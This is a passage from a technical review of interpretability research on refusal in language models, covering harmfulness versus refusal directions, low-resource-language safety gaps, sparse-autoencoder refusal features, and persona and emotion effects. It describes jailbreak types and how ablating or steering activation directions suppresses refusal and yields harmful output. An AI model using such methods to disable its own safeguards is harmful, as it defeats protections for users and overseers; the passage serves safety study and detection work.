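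Poor translation is a less likely explanation for the results in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), because native speakers corrected the prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They also wrote versions adapted to local culture. At layer 16 of a Mistral, a Llama and a Qwen model, 11 of the 12 directions from the literal translations had a cosine similarity between −0.15 and 0.14 with the English direction. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 0.46.

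The culturally adapted prompts gave almost the same directions as the literal ones, with cosines of at least 0.95, so the wording of the harmful prompts had little effect on the directions. But Oppong and colleagues used a fixed layer for their main comparison and did not test whether adding or removing the directions changed refusal.

### Harm without refusal

The English direction may carry information about harm in another language even when its cosine with that language's direction is low. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested this in 23 languages and three models. Average refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. They computed one direction from ten high-resource languages and scored prompts in the other languages by their component along it.

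These scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts. The AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, was over 0.85 in most languages. Aziz and colleagues call the vector a harmfulness direction, but they computed it the same way as the usual refusal direction, and removing it suppressed refusal in high-resource languages.

The AUC can be high even when the cosine is near zero. Suppose the English direction is (1, 0), and harmful and harmless prompts in another language differ on average by (1, 10). The cosine is only about 0.1. But if the first entry is normally distributed within each group with a standard deviation of 0.3, the AUC is about 0.99. The large difference in the second entry lowers the cosine but doesn't affect scores along the English direction.

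This cannot explain every disagreement between the two studies. In Llama, Oppong and colleagues found a cosine of −0.15 for Amharic, so harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average. They used different prompts and a different layer from Aziz and colleagues. *Minionese* reports that harm can be decoded in most languages, but that accuracy is close to chance in late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. It also reports that only the first direction of a refusal cone transfers well between languages.

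Harmful prompts can also be easy to distinguish from harmless ones and still not be refused, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while refusal depends on whether a score passes a threshold. Suppose English prompts average 3 when harmful and 1 when harmless, and the model refuses above 2. If both averages are 1.5 lower in another language, harmful prompts average 1.5 and harmless ones −0.5. The two groups are just as far apart, but the average harmful prompt no longer reaches the threshold. Adding 1 to every score in that language would raise the averages to 2.5 and 0.5, so the model would again refuse the average harmful prompt but not the average harmless one.

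Aziz and colleagues found such a downward shift in the scores of harmful prompts in low-resource languages. Adding the direction restored refusal in many cases, and low-resource languages needed more of it than high-resource ones. They used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language to adjust a classifier. During generation, they added the direction if the classifier labelled a prompt harmful and removed it otherwise. Across the six low-resource languages, refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless requests rose from 9.9% to 12.7%.

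The requests that the models still answered suggest a different problem in each model. In Gemma, the classifier had wrongly labelled 94% of them harmless. In Qwen, it had correctly labelled 68% of them harmful, but adding the direction had not produced a refusal. Qwen answered 52% of all harmful Amharic requests in this way. A lower score along the direction therefore cannot fully explain Qwen's failures, unless the edit was too weak. Aziz and colleagues set its strength from scores in high-resource languages and did not tune it for each low-resource language.

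## Experiments that separate recognising harm from refusing

Models often answer harmful requests in low-resource languages, even when a linear score on their activations still marks those requests as harmful. This may be because models represent a request's harmfulness separately from their decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using harmful prompts that Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models answered and harmless prompts that they refused.

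### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing. The request is the same either way, so in some cases the refusal probably forms at those tokens. The team therefore compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. At both positions, the model has processed the entire request.

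They sorted plain requests into four groups, according to whether each request was harmful and whether the model refused it. Two groups show the behaviour that developers want: harmful requests that the model refused, and harmless ones that it accepted. These served as reference groups. The other two, harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, were the test. For each test prompt with activation x, they compared

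s = cos(x, mean of refused harmful prompts) − cos(x, mean of accepted harmless prompts)

A positive s means the activation is closer to the refused harmful group. If a token position tracks harm, s should be positive for accepted harmful requests and negative for refused harmless ones. If it tracks refusal, the signs should be reversed.

At the last instruction token, the results tracked whether the instruction was harmful, while at the last prompt token they tracked whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues also checked the other template tokens and the last few tokens of the instruction, but only the last instruction token matched the pattern for harm in both test groups and all the models.

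At the instruction token, harmless requests that the model refused fell closer to the harmless group. Such requests often contain alarming words, so shared vocabulary is not a good explanation for this result. The result at the last prompt token is harder to interpret, as Zhao and colleagues point out. A model might refuse a harmless request because it mistakes the request for a harmful one, and the activation would then lie near the refused harmful group even if that position tracked only harm. Measuring distances cannot rule this out, so Zhao and colleagues turned to interventions.

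### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last prompt token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made all three models refuse harmless requests, so an ordinary steering test cannot distinguish the two directions. A model might refuse because the added direction made the request seem harmful or because it made words like "Sorry" more likely.

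The reply inversion task separates these possibilities by reversing the usual link between harm and refusal words. The prompt follows the request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and an instruction to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The correct answer is therefore a word models use to accept requests when the request is harmful, and a word they use to refuse when it is harmless. The table shows Zhao and colleagues' two examples.

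| Request | Answer without steering | Steered along the harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction's effects make sense if it changes the model's estimate of how harmful a request is. Adding it to an ordinary request leads to a refusal, but in the cake example it produces "Certainly", so it cannot simply promote words of refusal or words of acceptance.

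The cake example is weak evidence about the refusal direction. The unedited answer was already "No", so an edit with no effect would give the same result. The bomb example is more informative, because adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction represented harm, adding it should have reinforced "Certainly".

When the work appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly producing words associated with refusal. They added that if the prompt did not ask for one of the two words, steering could make the model sometimes decline to answer and sometimes say something like "No". The experiment therefore separates harm from refusal words more clearly than it separates harm from the decision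 to refuse.

A later replication supported the causal evidence in Qwen2.5-14B but not in Llama-3.1-8B. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) added a harmfulness direction in these two newer models and counted how many answers changed. In Qwen, 33% did. In Llama, 23% changed in the first test, but none changed in a second test that compared the harmfulness direction with random directions of the same length. If anything, the direction made Llama more likely to call a request safe in the second test.

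Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. This changed the models' behaviour but hardly changed the harm signal at the instruction token. The evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the length of a steering vector. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, had less uniform effects. They generally moved activations at the last prompt token towards the accepted group, but only some left the harm signal strong.

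### Does the harm signal survive when refusal fails?

If models still represent a request as harmful when they fail to refuse it, a detector could use that signal. Zhao and colleagues built one, called Latent Guard, which classifies a prompt by whether its activation at the instruction token is closer to those of harmful or harmless examples. Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of the harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta, correctly classified 17.8%.

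*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports a retest on a newer model, Gemma-4-31B, in which the harm signal was weakest for the requests that the model answered. Karne prepared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, which had the same aim but differed in how explicitly they stated it. Karne set Latent Guard's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary requests. Among the least explicit versions, Latent Guard caught 66% of the requests that Gemma refused but only 24% of those that Gemma answered.

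Llama Guard 3 did worse on the same requests, catching 26% and 4%, so the ranking of the two detectors did not change. The absolute figures are hard to compare with those from Qwen2 because the prompts were different and a stricter threshold catches fewer requests.

Karne also measured the harm signal, in units of its standard deviation across ordinary requests. It averaged 3.1 to 4.9 for harmful requests that Gemma refused and 1.2 to 1.5 for those it answered, depending on how explicit the wording was. If ordinary requests average about zero, the harmful requests that Gemma answered were closer to ordinary requests than to refused ones. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite at the same token position.

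It is better to compare different wordings of the same request, because the aim stays fixed. Gemma refused 344 requests in their bluntest wording but answered them in a softer one. The harm signal was 3.8 standard deviations lower for the softer wording, and the refusal signal was lower too. Most of the answers were harmful, so Gemma was not just answering milder requests.

These results are compatible with harmfulness and refusal having separate directions, because if refusal normally depends on the harm signal, weakening that signal should also weaken refusal. But they contradict the broader idea that a model which answers a harmful request usually still recognises the harm. That seems to be true of some failures but not of others, such as those caused by indirect wording.

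### What refusal depends on

A model might refuse because of a narrow signal for harm, or because of a broader representation of right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson tried to distinguish these possibilities in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, with an interchange test:

1. Write pairs of requests with similar wording but opposite moral status. One request might ask for help managing an employer's funds honestly, and its twin for help embezzling them.
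2. Run the model on one request, but replace part of its activations with the values from the twin.
3. Measure how far this moves the activation just before the reply along the refusal direction. Also measure how far it moves along a judgment direction, which separates approving from disapproving moral verdicts.
4. Repeat the test, but replace only the part of the activations that lies in a chosen subspace.

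The result is a ratio, which Reblitz-Richardson calls restricted transfer:

R(k) = shift when k dimensions are replaced ÷ shift when everything is replaced

The k dimensions come from differences between morally loaded and neutral texts. If the full replacement moves the activation by 0.08 along the refusal direction and the restricted one moves it by 0.02, R is 0.25. The table gives the results for OLMo-3. The refusal results use 42 pairs of requests.

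| Moral dimensions replaced (k) | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift along the refusal direction | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Shift along the judgment direction | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Including more than the first three dimensions of the moral subspace kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal levelled off. Replacing only the component along a single harm direction had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, about the same as that level. Random directions had almost no effect. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and only a little on the model's wider moral knowledge.

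The contrast with judgment is uncertain. Reblitz-Richardson's one confidence interval for the difference between the two kinds of transfer ran from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Settling the question would take about 140 pairs. The test also measured movement along a direction, not actual refusals. In a related test, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of even the most serious requests.

Even if the plateau is real, a value of 0.33 means that the harm direction accounted for only a third of the effect. The other two thirds came from differences between the twins that the experiment did not identify. These could include topic and wording, since a request about embezzlement contains different words from one about honest bookkeeping. So the test is better evidence that refusal uses little moral content beyond harm than that it uses the harm direction alone.

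The results differed for other models. In the table below, the moral subspace has 16 dimensions for OLMo-3 at layer 16 and for Qwen.

| Model | Harm direction only, effect on refusal | Moral subspace, effect on refusal | Moral subspace, effect on judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 16 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 12 | not given | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
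| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 | 0.54 | about 0.66 |

In Llama, the moral subspace accounted for as large a share of the effect on refusal as of the effect on judgment, and a clearly larger share than the harm direction did, so refusal seems to use broad moral content. In Qwen, refusal used more than the harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to show whether it used less of the moral subspace than judgment did. For the fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson had only cosines and no interchange results. Its refusal direction was closer to harm than to the rest of the moral subspace, but cosines do not show what causes the model to refuse.

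The gap between judgment and refusal in OLMo-3 also depends on the layer. It was 0.42 at layer 16 but only 0.10 at layer 12, the layer used for the comparison with Llama. The two models still differ greatly at layer 12 in how much of the moral subspace refusal uses.

Removing the refusal direction gave independent support for the result in Llama, where accuracy on moral questions fell from 75% to 60%. Removing random directions of the same length left it at about 75%. Accuracy in OLMo-3 and Qwen stayed within the range of the random controls. Yet Llama's refusal and judgment directions were the closest to perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.08, compared with 0.10 in OLMo-3 and 0.32 in Qwen. As with refusal directions found by optimisation, a low cosine does not show that two directions work independently.

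When Reblitz-Richardson removed the judgment direction from one layer of OLMo-3, refusals of harmful requests rose from 62% to 74%, while removing random directions changed nothing. Removing the refusal direction from the same layer also raised refusals, to 78%. Some requests switched from refusal to compliance, but more switched the other way. Since removing the refusal direction should have reduced refusals, the effect of removing the judgment direction is hard to interpret too.

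### Longer conversations and replies in progress

A harmful aim may emerge over several turns of a conversation even when no single message looks alarming. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied such conversations in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A linear direction separated harmful from harmless conversations more accurately as the conversations went on, especially in the middle and late layers. This direction had a low cosine similarity with the direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that the attacks do not work by preventing the model from recognising harm.

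That conclusion goes somewhat further than the measurements. They measured separation by AUC, which can be high even when harmful conversations score too low to trigger a refusal, as the results from low-resource languages illustrate. The increase over time may also simply reflect later messages stating the harmful aim more explicitly, as Husieva and Alvarez mention. Karne's results show how much explicit wording can raise the harm signal. The study also used success and failure as a proxy for refusal, and it included no interventions.

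In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to the model's reply, computing new harmfulness and refusal directions from activations averaged over its first 32 tokens. At layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness directions from the prompt and the reply were similar, as were the two refusal directions, but harmfulness and refusal were nearly perpendicular. This pattern is stronger evidence that the two are distinct than a low cosine alone, because one would not expect unrelated directions to match across positions. At layer 12, however, all four directions were closely aligned. They found a similar structure in five model families.

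They also compared three types of jailbreak. Role-play prompts left the harm signal in place but lowered the refusal signal, which fits Zhao and colleagues' account. Disguising a request as code lowered both signals. Rewording a request lowered the harm signal, as in Karne's study, but raised the refusal signal. The model complied anyway, so a high reading along the refusal direction at that layer was not enough to make it refuse.

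During the replies, the harm signal returned, strongly for role-play and rewording and more weakly for requests disguised as code. Chua and colleagues take this to mean that the model recognises harmful content while it is writing it. But the way they built the directions allows another interpretation. Let H, B and R be the average activations during harmful, benign and refusing replies. Apart from their length, the directions are

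harmfulness = H − B

refusal = R − H

If R − H and H − B are perpendicular, then (R − H)·(H − B) = 0, so R·(H − B) = H·(H − B). Refusals (R) therefore score as high on the harmfulness direction (H − B) as harmful replies (H) do. This score may show that the conversation concerns something harmful, but not whether the model's own reply is harmful.

Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned models so that harmful prompts and replies would activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together. The average success rate across several types of jailbreak fell to less than a quarter of its earlier level in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as expected if a gap between recognising harm and refusing had made the attacks possible. But the training also included ordinary examples of refusals, so the improvement cannot all be credited to linking the directions.

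Evidence from the weights does not depend on directions. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the parameters that contribute most to harmful replies but little to ordinary tasks. Setting at most about one in 100,000 parameters to zero greatly reduced harmful output under jailbreaks. The models could still recognise harmful requests, refuse them and explain the risks. Removing random parameters of similar size did not have this effect.

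The study separates the ability to produce harmful content from the ability to recognise it. It is weaker evidence on whether recognising harm is separate from refusing, because the edited models could still do both. Refusal did change somewhat, since the models refused more ordinary requests than before the edit.

### Two directions, or the first two of many

Using separate directions for harmfulness and refusal lets a linear account explain how a model can refuse a request that it represents as harmless, or answer one that it represents as harmful. Each concept can have its own linear probe and steering vector. This means giving up the claim that a single direction fully explains how a model handles harmful requests.

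There is little reason to think two directions are enough, though. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. Husieva and Alvarez found low to moderate cosine similarities between harmfulness directions from different attack methods. In OLMo-3, most of the effect on refusal came from outside the harm direction. "Harmfulness" may cover a group of related features, just as "refusal" turned out to cover several directions.

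A linear account can include more than one direction, since features with several dimensions can still behave linearly in Olah's sense. None of these experiments tests whether harm and refusal together behave this way. A direct test would add the same amount of harm signal to many different requests and check whether the refusal signal always rises by the same amount. The step from the last instruction token to the end of the prompt is a likely place for this to fail, because there the model has to turn a degree of harm into a choice between answering and refusing. The evidence for a second direction therefore supports the claims that linear methods can detect and change these concepts, at least in some models, but it makes a complete description with one or two directions much less plausible.

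## What else the refusal direction carries

Harmfulness is not the only concept connected with refusal. Removing the refusal direction also affects accuracy on common misconceptions, moral judgment and how readily models agree with users. There are three possible explanations for such links:

- Overlap: the model stores refusal and another concept along directions that are not perpendicular, so an edit to one disturbs the other.
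- Confounded prompts: the model stores the two separately, but the prompts behind the direction differed in both, so the vector contains both.
- A causal link: the model uses one concept to compute the other.

Better prompts would remove a confound but not an overlap, and a low cosine does not rule out a causal link.

### How much overlapping directions interfere

Superposition makes some overlap unavoidable, and the unwanted effects are called polysemantic interference. Suppose refusal has the unit direction r, honesty has the unit direction v, and the cosine between them is c. If a prompt activates only honesty, with value z, its activation is zv. This has a component of zc along r, so ablating r leaves zv − zcr. The reading along v is then

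v·(zv − zcr) = z − zc² = z(1 − c²)

Ablating the refusal direction removes a fraction c² of the honesty reading, where c is the cosine between the refusal and honesty directions. The loss is 9% at a cosine of 0.3 and 36% at 0.6. At 0.016, a typical size for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, it is less than 0.03%.

Adding αr changes the honesty reading by αc, whatever its starting value. With z = 5, α = 10 and c = 0.3, the reading rises from 5 to 8, whereas ablation would lower it only to 4.55. A long steering vector can therefore change the reading of a feature that overlaps only weakly with refusal much more than ablation does.

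The effect of an added vector on behaviour depends on how later layers respond. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) approximates the change in a later feature as α times the dot product of the added vector and the direction to which that feature is most sensitive. This direction may differ from the one along which the model stores the feature. Duan tried to predict the side effects of steering 300 features in each of four models. In GPT-2 Small, the best predictor was how crowded a feature's direction was by its neighbours. Other statistics predicted better in other models, so geometric overlap alone is not a reliable guide to interference.

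### Splitting a direction into features

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + e

Each dᵢ is a fixed feature direction, zᵢ is how strongly the feature fires on this input, b is a constant, and e is the error that remains. Training favours a small error and few non-zero values of z. Averaging this equation over harmful and harmless prompts and subtracting gives the difference-in-means direction:

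r = Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + … + Δₘdₘ + Δe

Here Δᵢ is the average value of feature i on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. Suppose a weapons feature averages 2 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, while a politeness feature averages 0.5 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones. Then r contains 2 times the weapons direction minus 0.5 times the politeness direction, even if the model doesn't use politeness to decide whether to refuse.

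The error term can be large even with hundreds of features. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, ranked about 16,000 features in Gemma 2 9B by their cosine with a refusal direction. The top 400 could reproduce a component with 68% of the direction's length, and the top 1,600 could reproduce one with 84%. Random sets of the same sizes would reach only about 33% and 67%, since activations in this model have 3,584 dimensions.

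The features also depend on how researchers train the autoencoder. A larger dictionary usually splits concepts into narrower features. When Duan switched from a dictionary of 32,000 features for Llama-3.1-8B to one of 128,000, he could still predict the side effects of steering, but the predictions became less reliable for selecting features that steer with few side effects.

### Shared and specialised refusal features

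For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues applied existing autoencoders to Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B at the token just before the reply. For each of their 11 kinds of refusal, they scored every feature:

score = share of refused harmful prompts on which it fires − share of answered harmless prompts on which it fires

A feature that fires on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second scores 0.8. Steering used the ten highest-scoring features because results on validation prompts were best with around ten.

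Joad and colleagues looked for a shared core by listing the top 1,000 of Gemma's 16,384 features for each kind of refusal. The paper gives two different counts, 517 and 893, for the features that appeared in all 11 lists at layer 20. The researchers conclude that refusal has a core of shared features and a long tail of specialised ones. A language model labelled the top features based on the prompts that activated them most. Labels for the shared features included requests for harmful content and disinformation. Labels for the specialised features included ridicule, for hate speech, and audio transcription, for requests beyond the model's abilities.

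The size of the core is doubtful because directions with a higher cosine similarity don't always share more features. The list for hate speech shares 936 features with the list for requests that treat the model as a person, although the cosine between those two directions is only 0.42. It shares only 771 with the list for another set of unsafe requests, although the cosine between those directions is 0.88. Tied scores might explain this. A feature that never fires on either group scores zero, so if fewer than 1,000 features score above zero, features tied at zero fill the rest of each list, and a sorting program may select the same ones every time.

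The labels are uncertain too. Feature 7137 received a label about missing input when the prompts came from all the datasets, but one about malware and publishing private information when the prompts were only crime-related requests. Either the feature responds to several concepts, or the labels reflect the examples more than the feature.

Joad and colleagues then averaged the 10 feature directions for each kind of refusal and added the result to the activations. With strong steering, refusal in Gemma rose from 50% to 71–100% for harmful prompts and 65–100% for harmless ones, much as it did with difference-in-means directions. Random features had much weaker effects. In Llama, 10 of the 11 directions led to more refusals of harmless prompts than of harmful ones, which fits poorly with the idea of a single control that raises refusal of every prompt. With the direction for crime, for example,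 the model refused 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of harmful ones.

The paper also describes a test that sets the selected features to zero, but reports no result. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma 2 9B. Zeroing the 800 features closest to the refusal direction led to coherent harmful answers on about 16% of requests that the model normally refused. No single feature had an effect above 4%. Refusal in this model therefore does not depend on just one or a few features.

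Changing the activation by the same amount along the refusal direction, at the same layer, had a larger effect than zeroing the features. At the largest size compared, the figures were 50% for the direction and 21% for zeroing the features. The part of the direction that the features could not reproduce explains only some of this gap, since the direction still reached 41% without it.

### The cost of amplifying refusal features

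O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found that strengthening refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, damaged its general ability (*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*). This would be expected if refusal and general ability shared features. They looked for features that were active while the model refused a request about making a Molotov cocktail, chose the one that most consistently increased refusal, and held it at a fixed high value. The table gives percentages.

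| Value of the feature | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

The model never refused a benchmark question, so over-refusal does not explain the lower scores. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar trade-off. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that refusal features might be deeply entangled with general abilities.

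Their own control experiment points to a different explanation, which is that strongly amplifying a single feature seems to damage model performance in general. Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy could lower benchmark scores even more, and it led the model to credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports similar damage in Gemma 3 12B, where amplifying each of three candidate reasoning features lowered accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%.

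Luo and colleagues provide the best test because they strengthened refusal in one model by two methods. Unedited, Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers to 91% of the test prompts. Amplifying refusal features and adding an ordinary refusal direction each reduced this to 30%. Amplifying the features lowered the GSM8K score by 19 percentage points and the MMLU score by 6, while adding the direction lowered them by 3 and 1. With larger edits, the GSM8K score fell to 4% with the features but stayed at 68% with the direction. Both methods strengthened refusal, so most of the damage must come from how the features were amplified rather than from stronger refusal itself.

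The zeroing experiments on Gemma 2 9B are consistent with this. Zeroing 800 refusal features left its GSM8K score at about 71%, close to the original 70%, while zeroing 1,600 random features cut it to 38% and barely affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, however, zeroing refusal features left the GSM8K score 44 to 50 points lower than edits of equal size along the refusal direction did. Many of this model's apparently harmful answers were also spurious. In one condition, a safety classifier counted 48% of replies as harmful, but a classifier that checked whether the reply did what the request asked counted only 1%.

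### Persona

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) argue that refusal depends on the character a model adopts. They computed a direction for a compliant persona by contrasting prompts that told the model to be compliant with prompts that told it to be the opposite. Adding this direction cut refusal of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen2.5-7B. However, 56% of Llama's replies were degenerate text, so its lower refusal rate only partly reflects obedience.

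The persona and refusal directions had a cosine of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona vector does not work by directly cancelling refusal. But they added the vector at three times a reference length, so in Llama it pushed the activation 3 × 0.18 = 0.54 reference lengths opposite the refusal direction. Whether this push could matter depends on how many reference lengths separate refused and answered prompts along that direction.

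They then removed the persona component at various layers:

| Llama-3.1-8B, persona added at layer 20 | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 1.6% |
| Persona removed at layer 18 | 1.9% |
| Persona removed at layer 20 | 96.8% |
| Persona removed at layer 22 | 85.9% |
| Persona removed at layer 24 | 49.8% |
| Random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% |

Zhong and Li take the results as evidence that persona controls whether a late layer expresses refusal. The result at layer 20 is not very informative, because the removal cancels the vector right after it is added. At layer 18, the vector has not yet been added. The results at layers 22 and 24 are more informative, because they show that much of the suppression happens after layer 22 and requires the persona component to be present there.

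These results do not distinguish a causal link from overlap, because removing the persona vector also removes the part of it that opposes the refusal direction. A direct test would add only the part of the persona vector perpendicular to the refusal direction. If refusal still collapsed, overlap at that layer could not be the reason. There is some indirect evidence for a causal link, because adding the refusal direction back at two late layers restored refusal to only 65.5%, which suggests that cancellation may not be the whole explanation.

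A compliant persona is also close in meaning to a persona that does not refuse. Some of the questions used to compute the direction asked for facts without "warnings or caveats", so the direction may already contain a difference in refusal. Since Zhong and Li always added the persona first, the experiment does not show how much persona affects refusal in an unedited model.

### Emotional wording

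Changing a prompt's wording avoids the problem of artificial activations. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) placed first-person emotional statements before 512 requests without changing the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal of harmless requests rose from 17.2% to 21.4%, and activations moved towards refusal along a direction from a linear probe. Emotional wording therefore affects refusal, possibly because the model treats distress as a reason for caution or because its representations of emotion and refusal overlap.

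If the shift along the probe direction caused the extra refusals, reversing it should remove them. The table shows what happened in Llama.

| Edit to emotional prompts | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 0% |
| Shift along the refusal direction reversed | 21.4% | 6.2% |
| Shift along a random direction reversed | 19.5% | 7.7% |
| Shift in a set of refusal features reversed | 18.8% | 0% |

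Reversing the single direction did not help. Reversing the shift in several sparse features removed more than half of the increase, but it reduced refusals of harmless requests by only 0.8 percentage points more than the random edit did. Its clearer advantage over the random edit was that the model still refused every harmful request.

The probe direction may be a poor refusal direction. In Qwen3-8B, adding or subtracting it changed refusal of harmless requests exactly as much as a random direction. The failed reversal therefore does not show that emotion affects refusal through a separate mechanism.

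### Phrasing and other confounds

A direction that seems to track harm may instead track the form of a sentence. One informal test covered nine models, from DistilGPT-2 with 82 million parameters to Llama-3.1-8B. To separate the effect of phrasing from that of content, it used 20 groups of four sentences. One group consisted of "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb", the same request about a candle, and a declarative statement about each.

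The measure was partial η², the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. Along the chosen direction, it averaged 0.638 for phrasing and 0.083 for content. The neutral version scored higher than the harmful one in 77% of the groups.

But this test used a direction built from 15 pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", instead of the standard refusal direction. There was no check that adding or removing this direction changed refusal. The standard method compares harmful and harmless instructions, which reduces the difference in phrasing. A refusal direction should also respond most strongly when a request is combined with harmful content, since a statement about bombs contains no request to refuse. The interaction between phrasing and content was only 0.002, which suggests the chosen direction did not measure refusal.

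A second direction, the first principal component of the differences between paired harmful and neutral requests with the same phrasing, gave 0.613 for phrasing and 0.006 for content. This may be weaker evidence than it looks. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, so it may have discarded the difference that all the harmful requests had in common. For example, if the differences are (2, 3), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, −3), their average is (2, 0), but the first principal component is (0, 1).

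Confounds can also affect the selection of sparse features. One comparison method in *REINS* (2026) takes harmful prompts from safety benchmarks that have no matched safe prompts, so it compares them with a generic set. Features selected this way may respond to the style of a benchmark instead of its harmful content.

One remedy is to compare only harmful prompts with each other. *ALTSTEER* (2026) computes its refusal vector by subtracting the average activation for harmful prompts that the model answered from the average for those it refused. Luo and colleagues used the same contrast. In one comparison by Joad and colleagues, directions of this kind had an average cosine similarity of only 0.47 with directions computed by contrasting refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones. Both kinds of direction use the average for refused harmful prompts, which could account for much of that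 similarity.

The harmful requests that a model answers tend to be less explicit than the ones it refuses, as in Karne's study. A vector computed from the difference between these two sets may therefore contain explicitness as well as refusal, unless the sets are matched for wording.

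## How the directions change across layers and during training

To find a refusal direction, a researcher chooses a layer, a token position and a version of the model, as well as the prompts. Each of these choices can change the vector and its effects.

### Readable before it matters

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so one concept can lie along different directions at different depths. Suppose that after an early layer, the last token's activation is (1, 0) for harmful requests and (0, 0) for harmless ones. A later layer's attention step uses the words of the request to add 3 to the second entry if the request is harmful, and the model refuses if that entry ends up above 1. The difference in means is (1, 0) before the later layer and (1, 3) after it, and the cosine between them is only 0.32. A linear probe can perfectly separate harmful from harmless requests at both depths. But ablating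 (1, 0) before the later layer has no effect on refusal, because that layer uses the words of the request and not the first entry. Ablating (1, 3) after the later layer sets both entries to 0, so the model complies.

*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) reports that activations on harmful prompts become more similar to the refusal direction with each layer, up to the layer the direction came from. Some of this rise is expected, since the direction should fit best at that layer.

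*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) measured how well directions could be read at several depths and what removing them did. Audio language models attach a speech front end to a text model that already has safety training. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a component called the projector passes the processed audio to a 28-layer language model. Foo and Lee turned 588 harmful requests into synthetic speech, paired each with a harmless prompt on the same subject, and computed a separate difference-in-means direction at each site. They then tested the effect of ablating each direction on kinds of harm not used to compute it.

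The measure of refusal is the log-odds that the reply opens with a word like "Sorry" instead of one like "Sure". It averaged 6.85 without any edit.

| Where the direction was removed | Change in the margin |
|---|---|
| Projector, one direction | −0.013 |
| Projector, 16 dimensions | −0.14 |
| Language model, layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

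At layer 8, the direction already separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of at least 0.997, but removing it had almost no effect. At layer 16, removing it divided the odds of a refusal by about 1,200. Random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02 at any site.

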